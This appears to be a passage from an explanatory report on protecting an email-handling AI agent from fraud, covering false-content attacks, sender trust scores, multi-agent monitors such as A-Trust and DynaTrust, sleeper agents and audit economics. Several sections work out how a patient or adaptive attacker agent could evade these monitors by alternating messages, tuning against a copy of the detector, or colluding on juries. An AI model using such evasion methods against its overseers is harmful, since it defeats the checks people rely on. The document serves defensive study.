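Checking the domain also does not show what the sender may ask for. A supplier may send invoices but has no right to see a competitor's. The company can handle this by listing what the agent may do for each sender, even when the message is genuine. The bank account is harder to check, because a list of permissions cannot show whether the account details are true. Somebody has to compare them with other evidence, for example by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

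Defences against prompt injection mostly check for planted commands, so they can miss a false account number. CausalArmor's influence test also cannot distinguish a false account number from a true one.

### False claims without hidden commands

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, October 2025) measured how readily language models pass on false information of this kind. The experiment used 60 invented cases, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each case, an agent working on a user's task had found a document, such as an advertisement for an investment fund returning 8% to 12% a month. The agent had to say whether it would pass the document on to the user.

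Schlichtkrull tried 19 models, first without help and then with a sentence refuting the document, a warning about its source, or both.

| Help given to the model | Lowest share of false documents passed on | Average of 19 models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 88% | 98.3% |
| Fact-check | 3.3% | 39% | 76.7% |
| Source warning | 0% | 15% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 5% | 31.7% |

Without help, the results depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4, the least vulnerable model overall, passed along none of the ten false health documents but all ten fake charities. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. A sceptical prompt helped a little. Grok 3 passed along 65% of the documents with its official prompt, which includes advice about sources, and 70% with that advice removed.

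The test probably overstates how much the fact-checks and warnings help. Every document was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, and no false positive rate was reported. The fact-checks and warnings were also always right. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that the best automated fact-checkers correctly verify only 60% to 65% of real-world claims, and that attackers can plant false evidence where a fact-checker will look.

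### Checking only the claims that seem to matter

Searching for evidence takes time and money, so Schlichtkrull proposes that agents do it selectively. An agent would first rank the claims it encounters. It would accept or reject some after a quick check, because little depended on them or because they seemed clearly true or false, and would investigate the rest. Human fact-checkers prioritize claims in a similar way.

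The experiment did not test this selection rule. Schlichtkrull wrote the fact-checks and warnings in advance and supplied them for all 60 cases, so the results cannot show how many false claims an agent would have chosen not to check. Suppose an agent checks half of the false claims and its fact-checker refutes 65% of those, so that about a third of all the false claims come with a refutation. If the model passes on 39% of the refuted claims and 88% of the rest, as in the averages above, 72% of the false claims get through, compared with 39% when every claim came with a fact-check.

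An adaptive attacker could do better by making a false claim look minor or obviously true. Schlichtkrull points out that wording is a poor guide to truth, and even human experts do no better than chance when they use it to spot deception. A ranking based on wording would therefore have the same weakness as the first stage of a cascade.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search for information over many steps and then write a report. They created 5,933 misleading documents, keeping only those that five language models with web search all recognised as misleading. Adding one of these documents to the material an agent could find raised the share of reports endorsing its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average.

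Three of the five models that had recognised the documents also powered the agents that the documents misled. These models could check a document when asked, but often did not during a long task. Prompting the agent to verify its evidence and having a second agent recheck the finished report each reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking evidence each time the agent adds it to its notes or conclusions, which would take more work than a single check at the end.

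An agent can also be misled when most of its sources are honest. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models accepted a fabricated claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results supported it, and at least 98% of the time when five or more did. The other results may not have mentioned the claim.

### Scoring senders by their record

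An agent that often deals with the same senders can also consider how they have behaved before. A common formula for this is the Beta score:

score = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2).

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of past messages that a check or later events showed to be good or bad. The score is the average of a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each level of reliability is, given the record so far. The added 1 and 2 give a sender with no record a score of 0.5.

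After 98 good messages, a sender's score is 99/100, or 0.99. Five bad messages lower it only to 99/105, or 0.94. This small drop is reasonable if an honest sender has made a few mistakes, but it also helps an attacker who sent 98 good messages to build trust. Designers therefore often count bad messages more heavily. If each one counts as ten, the five bad messages lower the score to 99/150, or 0.66.

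A heavy penalty also hurts honest senders. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, work out where such a score settles in the long run. If a share *p* of a sender's messages are good and each bad one counts *w* times,

long-run score = *p*/(*p* + *w*(1 − *p*)).

With a tenfold penalty, an honest sender who is wrong 5% of the time ends up with a score of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or 0.66, the same as the attacker who has just sent five harmful messages. A sender who is never wrong gets the same score if the check wrongly flags 5% of their messages.

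The basic score also treats all messages alike. A sender can build trust with a hundred correct replies about meeting times, then use that trust to send one fraudulent invoice. Similarly, someone gained access to PyTorch's test machines after correcting a typo.

### Forgetting old evidence

The longer a sender's good record, the less a few bad messages affect its score. To prevent this, a system can multiply its counts of good and bad messages by a number slightly below 1 before it adds each new message. Nipu and colleagues use 0.985. At that rate, a message loses half its weight after 46 more messages, and the whole record never weighs more than about 67 new messages. If a sender has 1,000 good messages, five bad ones lower its score from 0.985 to 0.91 with this discounting, compared with 0.999 to 0.994 without it.

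Forgetting also erases evidence of bad conduct. Suppose a sender with 98 good messages sends five bad ones, which each count ten times as much as a good one. The sender needs 360 more good messages to return to a trust score of 0.9 without forgetting, but only about 136 with it, so a patient attacker can attack again sooner.

This rate of forgetting also caps every sender's score at 0.985, so a company that set its exemption threshold at 0.99 would exempt nobody. If old records fade with time instead of with each new message, the scores of silent senders drift back towards 0.5. An honest supplier who writes once a quarter then loses most of its good record, and an attacker can shed a bad record by waiting.

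### What agents disclose to those they trust

Trust can also make an agent less careful with its own information. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 19 invented scenarios set in companies, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony. In each, one agent held confidential information and another asked it for help. The task required sharing only the minimum information, such as a team's total pay but not individual salaries.

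Xu and colleagues set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They ran 1,488 conversations, which they call interaction chains, using four families of model and three software frameworks for connecting agents. Then they counted how often the first agent disclosed more than the task required. These are the results in one framework, AgentScope:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
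|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Every model over-disclosed more often as trust rose. The rate also varied by framework. At the lowest trust level, DeepSeek over-disclosed in 12% of conversations in AgentScope and 38% in AutoGen.

The "paradox" is that trust is supposed to help agents complete their tasks but also make them less secure. The evidence that it helps them complete tasks is weak, because the success rates Xu and colleagues quote for Llama are identical to its over-disclosure rates, and the chart they cite for the success rates shows over-disclosure.

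Two defences reduced Llama's over-disclosure at the highest trust level, which was 71% without them. Splitting the confidential information among several agents cut it to 38%, and having a guardian agent review replies before they went out cut it to 36%. Both figures are still far above Llama's 5% at low trust with no defence.

The experimenters in the study assigned trust to the agents rather than having them earn it. In some scenarios, they told the first agent that it trusted the other one "very much". The results therefore suggest what an attacker could gain from a high trust score, but not how hard it would be to get one.

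### A-Trust

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, a system that checks every message between agents and keeps a record of each sender. A-Trust measures a small Llama model's attention to each message, using the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token affects what the model computes next. Six simple classifiers then use these measurements to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any estimate exceeds its threshold, the system discards the message.

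This takes about 0.4 seconds per message, compared with nearly 12 seconds for asking a language model to rate it. The classifier for factual errors is the weakest. On the researchers' own dataset, it wrongly flagged 33% of messages that had no such errors, so A-Trust asks another model to check the facts with Google Search in doubtful cases.

He and colleagues tested four published attacks on small groups of agents working on physics, programming, general reasoning and mathematics problems. A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, about 83% on average, and wrongly flagged about 8% of ordinary ones. A separate rule removed any agent if more than 80% of its messages over the latest 20 queries had been flagged. It removed every malicious agent and no honest ones.

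### Whether A-Trust would catch a patient attacker

The attackers in these tests did not build trust before attacking. He and colleagues argue that A-Trust would catch attackers who did, because it checks every message and the record would leave them "exposed once they deviate". They did not test this claim.

A-Trust's handling of messages is sound because it checks them even when the sender has a clean record. It is as likely to catch a harmful message from such an agent as one from a newcomer, so an attacker gains little by behaving well first.

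The part about removal is much weaker. The rule removes an agent only when at least 17 of its latest 20 messages have been flagged. If an agent sends one message per query, it could send 20 clean messages and then 17 harmful ones before the system removed it. At a catch rate of 83%, about three of the harmful messages would get through.

An agent that alternated harmful and harmless messages could avoid removal almost indefinitely. Even if A-Trust flagged all ten harmful messages in a set of 20, it would remove the agent only if it also wrongly flagged at least seven of the ten harmless ones. While the agent remained, A-Trust would miss one or two harmful messages in every 20.

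Lowering the threshold to nine flags would soon exclude the alternating agent. Assuming that false alarms are independent, an honest agent would reach nine flags by chance in about one in 100,000 sets of 20 messages. However, an agent that attacked in every fourth message could still last much longer than the alternating agent.

An attacker without access to the real system could build a copy of A-Trust and adjust messages until the copy lets them through. A-Trust relies on a Llama model that anyone can download, and its developers, He and colleagues, have released their data and code. They also dismiss this kind of attack, on the grounds that the attacker would need access to the system.

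### DynaTrust

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to stop sleeper agents, which work normally until something triggers them. A small language model screens every instruction that one agent sends another. It lets clearly harmless instructions through and refers the rest to a jury of other agents. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its trust score and its stated confidence.

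The outcome then changes the sender's score, a version of the Beta score that heavily penalizes harmful instructions and gives more weight to critical tasks. If the score falls below 0.3, the system isolates the agent and starts a replacement.

Li and colleagues mixed ordinary programming tasks with harmful requests at a ratio of five to one and averaged the results over four agent frameworks and five models.

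| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Not applicable | 85.4% |
| Isolation after one offence | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

Isolating an agent after one offence blocked slightly more attacks but left far more work undone. The main benefit of the score was allowing the system to tolerate an honest agent's occasional mistakes.

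That tolerance also helps attackers. In a 100-turn trial, a sleeper agent mixed attacks with useful work. Its score dropped after attacks such as those at turns 7 and 34, then partly recovered. The system did not isolate the agent until turn 69, although the jury could still block individual attacks before then.

In DynaTrust, a replacement agent starts with a clean trust score and without its predecessor's memory. Replacing an agent solves the problem if the attacker had corrupted its memory, but not if the attacker can corrupt the replacement in the same way. Every agent starts with a score of 1.0, so a new attacker has full trust immediately.

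The sleeper agents followed preset triggers and did not adapt to their scores. An adaptive attacker could stop attacking whenever its score neared 0.3. If the penalty were tenfold, the long-run formula implies that an agent could stay above 0.3 with 18% of its instructions judged harmful. A high score would also give the attacker more influence on juries. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group could protect its members by voting for one another.

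### Granting powers by several kinds of trust

If an agent has only one score, good behaviour in some areas can hide a serious weakness in another. In October 2026, Nipu and colleagues proposed keeping five scores for each agent, covering the reliability of its statements, its behaviour, its adherence to its role, its accountability to other agents and its compliance with institutional rules. Each is a Beta score that gives less weight to older evidence and applies a triple penalty for failures.

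A low score for reliability reduces the scores that depend on it. If *T* is an agent's score for behaviour, *R* is its score for reliability, and *C* is how far behaviour depends on reliability, from 0 to 1, then

usable score for behaviour = *T* × (1 − *C*(1 − *R*)).

Suppose an agent is pleasant to work with but has begun to state falsehoods, so that *T* is 0.82 and *R* is 0.13. If *C* is 1, its usable score for behaviour is only 0.11. The system combines the five usable scores in an average that stays close to the lowest score. It grants a capability, such as changing a database, only while that average and any individual scores the capability requires are high enough. It recalculates at every step, so it can withdraw a capability at any time.

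Nipu and colleagues simulated a single agent numerically, without running a language model. At step 80, the agent's reliability fell from about 90% to 30%, while its cooperative behaviour stayed at 93%. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew a risky capability 3.1 steps later on average.

That speed may be a problem, because an honest agent that made a few mistakes in a row could lose the capability too. Under the researchers' formula, three steps would lower the reliability score only from about 0.75 to 0.68. The capability's threshold was 0.55, so the combined score must have been close to the threshold before anything went wrong. Nipu and colleagues do not appear to report how often honest agents would lose the capability this way.

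The simulated attacker followed a script and did not react to the scores. The researchers' proof that an attacker cannot keep risky capabilities by behaving agreeably also assumes that the system can detect the drop in reliability. An attacker who stayed accurate until one harmful action would show no drop beforehand.

### Scores that add checks and scores that remove them

A-Trust and DynaTrust both check every message or instruction, whatever the sender's score.

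| System | What it checks at any score | What the score changes | Attackers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Trust | Every message | Whether the agent stays in the group | Agents that did not build trust first |
| DynaTrust | Every instruction, at least briefly | Whether the agent stays, and how much its vote counts | Sleeper agents with preset triggers |
| Trust-gated capabilities | Five kinds of conduct, at every step | What the agent may do | One scripted agent in a simulation |

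Systems like these add restrictions for senders with bad records, but they still run the basic check on senders with good ones. The company saves less money because it pays to check every message, but attackers have less reason to build trust.

Using a score to stop checks saves more, but the score can then stop responding to attacks. Suppose the company stops checking senders who reach 0.95 and counts each unchecked message as good. If a sender with 98 good messages then sends 50 harmful ones, its score rises from 0.990 to 0.993. Counting only checked messages would prevent the increase, but the score would stay at 0.990 however many attacks followed.

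Attackers can also benefit from a trusted agent's score. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* how one agent can extract the wrong user's identity from a conversation and pass it to a second agent, which assumes it is correct. They compiled their list of threats with AI assistance and did not test this one, but an attacker with a poor score could plausibly get false information accepted by persuading a trusted agent to repeat it.

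Some systems use trust only to decide how much weight an agent gives to others' opinions. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* models this with a formula from the social sciences. In a simplified version, an agent's new opinion is a share *g* of its starting opinion plus a share 1 − *g* of everyone's current opinions, weighted by trust. Suppose the honest agents all start at 0, an attacker always insists on 1, and each honest agent gives the attacker a weight of *w*. The honest agents settle at

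(1 − *g*)*w* / (1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *w*)).

If *g* is 0.2, cutting the attacker's weight from 20% to 5% lowers the final opinion from 0.44 to 0.17. But if *g* is 0, so that the honest agents keep no attachment to their starting opinion, their opinion eventually reaches 1 for any attacker weight above zero, and lowering the weight only delays this.

The company's email agent would be safer if a supplier's score affected only decisions where a mistake does little harm. The agent could confirm meetings with high-scoring suppliers by itself, while an employee would confirm every change of bank account by phone, whatever the score.

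## How often trusted senders must still be checked

A company that exempts known senders can still check a small random share of their mail, however good a sender's record. The share the company needs depends on what an attacker could gain and lose, and against some frauds no share is enough.

### What a 2% check catches

Of the company's million messages a day, 950,000 come from known senders. Checking 2% of these adds 19,000 checks a day, which cost $190 at one cent each. Checking all of them would cost $9,500 a day.

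Let *p* be the share of trusted messages that the company checks and *r* the recall of the check. The company catches a harmful message from a trusted sender with probability *pr*, which is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%. If *a* is again the share of attacks that arrive in trusted mail, then

share of attacks caught = *r*(1 − *a*) + *pra*.

When every attack comes from a trusted sender, the company now catches 1.8% of them instead of none.

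A sender who keeps attacking is increasingly likely to be caught at least once. If the checks are independent, the chance of catching at least one of *n* harmful messages is 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ, or about 60% for 50 messages. On average, the first catch comes at about the 56th harmful message.

The company can choose messages independently by drawing them at random, but the classifier's mistakes may not be independent. An attacker who repeatedly sends the same kind of message may have found wording that the classifier always misses. Suppose the classifier always recognises nine attackers in ten and never recognises the tenth. The chance of catching at least one of 50 messages is then 57%, slightly lower than if the mistakes were independent. After 200 messages it is 88% instead of 97%, and it can never rise above 90%. Having a person read part of the sample would help, because people and classifiers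 tend to miss different things.

Checking 2% of messages from known senders stops few attacks directly. In the first example, known senders sent 100 of the day's attacks, and the check would catch about two of them. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, it would also flag 76 harmless messages. The check is more useful for discouraging attackers and for estimating how much harm gets through.

### When an attack stops paying

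Suppose an attacker gains *G* if a harmful message gets through and loses *L* if the company catches it. The loss might include the weeks spent earning trusted status, or the risk of prosecution. The attacker's expected profit is

(1 − *pr*)*G* − *prL*.

This is zero or less when

*pr* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = $50 and *L* = $2,000, *pr* must be at least 50/2,050, or 2.4%. At a recall of 0.9, the company must check about 2.7% of trusted messages, which costs $257 a day, so the 2% rate is slightly too low.

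The same condition applies to an attacker who plans to continue until caught. At the 2.7% rate, the attacker gets 40 messages through on average and gains $2,000 from them, which equals the amount lost when caught. At 2%, about 55 messages get through, and the average profit is roughly $700.

The required rate climbs quickly with the size of the gain. These figures keep *L* at $2,000 and recall at 0.9:

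| Gain from one successful attack | Share of trusted messages to check | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.7% | $257 |
| $200 | 10.1% | $960 |
| $1,000 | 37.0% | $3,519 |
| $10,000 | 92.6% | $8,796 |
| $18,000 | 100% | $9,500 |
| $100,000 | No rate is enough | – |

To deter an attacker who stands to gain $100,000, *pr* would have to be 0.98, but it cannot exceed the recall of 0.9. Even if the company checks every message, the attacker has a one in ten chance of success, worth $10,000, against an expected loss of $1,800. Checking every message would also not be enough to deter fraudsters from sending invoices like the $88,000 ones sent in October 2026.

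The company therefore has to limit exemptions by what a message could do as well as by who sent it, for example by confirming every change of bank account by phone. If 20 trusted messages a day ask for such a change, confirming them all at five minutes per call takes under two hours a day. If the calls catch 99% of frauds, an attack is unprofitable unless the attacker stands to gain more than $198,000.

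The loss *L* also depends on how the attacker gained trusted status. Someone who rents an account for $30, the most that Horwitz's advertising agencies charged up front, may have little else to lose. The company would then have to check 69% of trusted messages to deter a $50 fraud. A thief using a hijacked account may lose even less, because the owner suffers the damage to the account's reputation.

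If the company checks a message only after the agent has acted on it, the attacker keeps the gain even when caught, and the condition becomes *pr* ≥ *G*/*L*. Checking every message then deters only attacks that would gain up to $1,800, down from $18,000.

### Why some attackers are not worth deterring

Audit games are mathematical models in which one side decides what to inspect and the other decides whether to cheat. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study a lender that scores loan applicants, who can either improve their finances or fake the evidence. For each kind of evidence, the lender chooses how often to detect fakes and how severe the penalty is. An applicant has no reason to fake when

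*p*Δ ≥ *D*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *D* is what the applicant saves by faking, and Δ is the difference between being accepted and being caught. This is the email condition in other letters, with *D* = *G* and Δ = *G* + *L*.

In their example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets for 0.2, and Δ is 2. Faking saves 0.4, so a 20% chance of detection removes the incentive. At 5%, the expected cost of faking is 0.3, so the applicant fakes the statement. At 40%, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

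One of their main theorems covers applicants who have different amounts to lose and a lender who must audit them all at the same rate. A low rate deters those with the most to lose, and each increase deters others with less to lose. The lender should stop raising the rate when the next increase would cost more than it is worth, even though some applicants will still cheat.

The email company faces the same choice. Suppose 100 people a day consider a $50 fraud from a trusted account, with different losses if caught:

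| Loss if caught | Number of people | Share of messages to check | Extra cost per day | Extra cost per person deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 90 | 2.7% | $257 | $3 |
| $200 | 9 | 22.2% | $1,854 | $206 |
| $20 | 1 | 79.4% | $5,429 | $5,429 |

If each fraud costs the company $500, it should check 22.2% of trusted messages and put up with the last attacker.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that full deterrence is optimal only as the cost of audits approaches zero. This holds when the number of attackers tapers off gradually towards those with the least to lose, because the last few cost so much to deter that it would be worthwhile only if audits were free. But the conclusion is too strong as a general rule. In the example, full deterrence would be worth paying for if the last fraud did more than $5,429 of damage, and the theorem allows for such cases.

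Audits can also harm honest people. In a simpler version of the model, where everyone tempted to cheat has the same incentives, auditing beyond the rate that deters them only produces more false accusations. For the email company, checking another 1% of trusted mail adds about 38 false alarms a day.

The company could instead raise *L*, for example by permanently blocking any supplier whose message the classifier flags. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few audits, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more audits. At a 2.7% check rate, an honest supplier who sends 1,000 messages a year has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in that year, so the company should confirm a fraud before it punishes anyone.

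Attackers may have several routes, such as email, calendar invitations and shared documents. Deterring them then requires enough checks on every route that would otherwise be worth using. If the total number of checks is capped, finding the best way to divide them among routes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. If the company can instead buy as many checks as it wants at a constant price, a fast method exists.

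These results assume that applicants know the audit rates and deal with the lender only once, and that the lender knows how their incentives vary. The chance of detection does not depend on the size of the lie.

### Setting the rate just above the threshold

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) consider an agency that pays benefits according to what applicants report about themselves. Each applicant is one of *m* types, and higher types receive larger payments. The agency announces an audit rate for each reported type and keeps to it. Audits always expose a lie, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. Where applicants could settle on more than one pattern of behaviour, Das and colleagues assume the one worst for the agency.

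Their first theorem gives a method for finding audit rates as close to the best as the agency likes, in a number of steps proportional to *m*². Applicants above a threshold tell the truth, and those below it all make whichever false claims benefit them most. The method is fast because the agency therefore has to compare only a limited number of candidate policies.

An exactly optimal checking rate may not exist. In one example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. An applicant entitled to 1 gains 1 from a successful lie but loses 3 if caught, ending up with 2 − 4 = −2 instead of 1. Lying therefore stops being worthwhile at a checking rate of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. At exactly 25%, these applicants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth and may all lie, which leaves the agency with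 a payoff of 0.25. Just above 25%, they all tell the truth, and the agency's payoff is almost 1.875. No rate is optimal because the agency could always do better by moving slightly closer to 25% without reaching it.

In practice, the checking rate should be a little above the threshold. An agency in this example that could audit only a fifth of applicants might deter nobody. Checking 2% of trusted mail would not deter an attacker with *G* = $50 and *L* = $2,000, but checking 3% would.

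Das and colleagues also show that higher penalties or cheaper audits never leave the agency worse off, since it can respond to a higher penalty by auditing less. Severe penalties look harmless in their model because, unlike Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, they do not allow for false accusations.

Another theorem shows that the agency gains nothing by waiting to see how many people make each claim before it sets its rates, as long as penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments. The theorem concerns the overall pattern of claims, not each applicant's history, so it does not settle whether a company should check senders with good records less often.

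Their simulations also support tolerating some dishonesty. When most applicants are entitled to the highest payment, the agency can do better by letting everyone claim it than by paying for enough audits to keep the rest honest.

### Keeping to the rate

Both models assume that the inspector commits to a rate of checking. A company may find this hard, because when deterrence works, random checks find almost nothing and look like a waste of money. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) analyses an inspector who cannot commit. In the simplest case, violations settle at the level where an inspection is just worth doing. If they fell below that level, the inspector would stop checking and violations would rise again.

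Suppose each fraud that gets through costs the email company $100. A one-cent check with a recall of 0.9 then pays for itself when one message in 9,000 is harmful, or about 106 trusted messages a day. If attackers have *G* = $50 and *L* = $2,000, the company ends up checking 2.7% of trusted mail and still loses about $10,300 a day to fraud. If it could commit to a slightly higher rate, these attackers would have no reason to attack, and it would spend little more than $257 a day on checks. One way to commit could be a budget for random checks that managers cannot cut after a quiet month.

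Attackers also have to know about the checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that concealed audits deter people only as much as those people believe the audits happen, so the company should announce that it checks some trusted mail at random. It can still keep secret which messages it picks.

Even an announced rate will not influence everyone. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2018) model a hospital that audits how staff use patient records in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*. Temporary workers may not know the audit policy, and a calculating employee may behave well for a while after a run of detections. They prove that against an opponent who adapts to the whole history of play, no audit method can guarantee results nearly as good as the best available strategy would have achieved. The email company should treat its required rate as an estimate, since it can only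 guess how attackers will respond.

### When lighter checks encourage compliance

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington gave a reason to inspect firms with good records less often. Many firms obeyed US pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. Harrington suggested that firms complied partly to earn lighter inspection later.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students, who acted as firms. A firm in the lightly inspected group had a 20% chance of inspection each period and paid a fine of 50 for a violation. In the strict group, the chance was 50% and the fine was 300. Inspectors moved any violator they caught in the light group to the strict one. In one version, a firm that passed an inspection in the strict group had a 90% chance of moving back.

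In that version, complying cost 200 a period. The expected fine in the strict group was only 150, so a firm that ignored the future would have cheated. But complying also gave a firm a 45% chance of returning to the light group. With a 90% chance that the game would continue after each period, complying in the strict group was worthwhile at any cost up to about 352. Economists call this extra incentive "enforcement leverage".

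Once the firm is back in the light group, it does best by cheating, because the expected fine there is only 10. With this strategy, it would spend 69% of its time in the light group and break the rules that whole time. The students responded in the direction the model predicts, but less sharply. They complied 11% of the time in the light group and 63% in the strict one.

Lighter inspection is a reward in this model partly because it lowers the expected fine for cheating. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that dividing firms into two groups reduces inspections only if the regulator accepts partial compliance. To make a firm comply all the time, the expected fine in the lightly inspected group must be at least as high as the cost of complying. The threat of being moved to the strict group adds no incentive, because a firm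 that always complies pays the same in both groups.

Friesen also found a scheme that needs fewer inspections than Harrington's when the compliance target is modest. The regulator never inspects the light group, moves firms into the strict group at random, and returns them to the light group when they pass an inspection. This could suit a regulator trying to reduce total pollution but would be a poor design for a company worried about one large fraud.

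In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat offenders, using data from 2007 to 2013. They simulated how plants would respond if the agency stopped escalating its fines but collected the same total, and estimated that emissions of major air pollutants would rise by 58%. The simulation draws on more than 2.5 million quarterly records. Escalation is easier to justify for factories than for email senders, because a factory cannot easily abandon its site and return under a new name.

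Economists have questioned Harrington's explanation. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) found that the result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) offers another explanation, in which the regulator tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

Lighter checks give an email sender more reason to stay honest if they also benefit senders who never cheat. For example, a trusted supplier might get faster replies and payment. Suppose these benefits are worth $1,000 over the rest of the relationship, and the supplier would lose them after a confirmed fraud. That raises *L* from $2,000 to $3,000 and lowers the rate needed to deter a $50 fraud from 2.7% to 1.8%, so checking 2% is now enough. The incentive works only if the supplier expects to keep dealing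 with the company and cannot easily start again under another name. The company must also keep making some checks, because otherwise the supplier could cheat without risking its trusted status.

This incentive does not deter a single large betrayal. For a $100,000 fraud, the extra $1,000 lowers the required *pr* only from 0.98 to 0.97, which the company cannot reach even by checking every message, because recall is 0.9. If the attacker plans to disappear after the payment, future treatment has no value to them and *L* does not rise. To deter this fraud, *L* would have to be at least $11,111 if the company checked every message, and about $5.5 million if it checked 2%.

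Making the loss of trusted status permanent would increase *L* but also punish honest suppliers. Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms by mistake, a group that nobody can leave eventually contains every firm. If each honest supplier had a 10% chance of a false alarm each year and the company did not confirm its alarms, about two thirds of honest suppliers would lose their trusted status within ten years.

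### Estimating harm in exempt traffic

When checks stop, no new results come in and past results lose their value. In the model by Che and colleagues, the risk of violations rises and falls over time, and the inspector can see this only by checking. An inspector who checks only when the immediate benefit exceeds the cost will stop once conditions look safe, and will not notice when they worsen. In the long run, this inspector does no better than one who ignores past data. The best policy sometimes includes checks whose cost exceeds their immediate benefit, because the inspector learns from them.

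Reports from victims arrive even when nobody is checking, so they can restore some of the value of past data. Che and colleagues also find that the inspector's advantage disappears if potential offenders can see the same detection records. The company can therefore announce its check rate but should keep the results private.

The company can estimate what share of its trusted mail is harmful by checking a random sample. Suppose it checks 3,000 messages in such a sample and finds none harmful. If a share *h* of all trusted messages is harmful, the chance of finding none is (1 − *h*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *h* is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on *h*. In general, the bound is roughly 3/*n* when a sample of *n* messages contains none that are harmful.

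That still allows for 950 harmful messages among the 950,000 that arrive each day. If there were really 100 a day, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 73% of the time. A larger sample gives a much tighter bound:

| Random sample with no harm found | Time needed at a 2% check rate | Upper bound per day if the check misses nothing | Upper bound per day with recall 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | About 4 hours | 950 | 1,054 |
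| 19,000 | 1 day | 150 | 166 |
| 133,000 | 1 week | 21 | 24 |
| 570,000 | 30 days | 5 | 6 |

The longer samples give an average over the whole period. If an attacker took over a supplier's account yesterday, the monthly figure would still look reassuring because the previous 29 days were quiet.

When the sample contains attacks, the company can estimate the daily total by dividing the number it finds by *pr*. Two confirmed attacks in one day's sample suggest 2/0.018, or about 111, in all trusted mail. The 95% range runs from about 13 to 400, so a single day's estimate is very rough. The company can also use the verdicts to keep each sender's trust score up to date.

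All these estimates depend on the classifier's recall for attacks by trusted senders, who may write more convincing messages than strangers do. To measure that recall, the company needs people to examine some of the messages that the classifier has passed. Reading 3,000 messages at ten seconds each takes a little over eight hours. Any message that gives new account details also needs a phone call.

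A single harmful message could cost $100,000, so capping the number of harmful messages does not cap losses. The company should sample more heavily among messages that could move money or release data. Press's square-root rule is one way to decide how much more heavily. To keep the estimate accurate, the company must weight each harmful message it finds by the inverse of its chance of being checked. A message with a 50% chance counts as two, and one with a 2% chance counts as 50. If the company never samples some kind of message, the estimate leaves out any harm those messages do.
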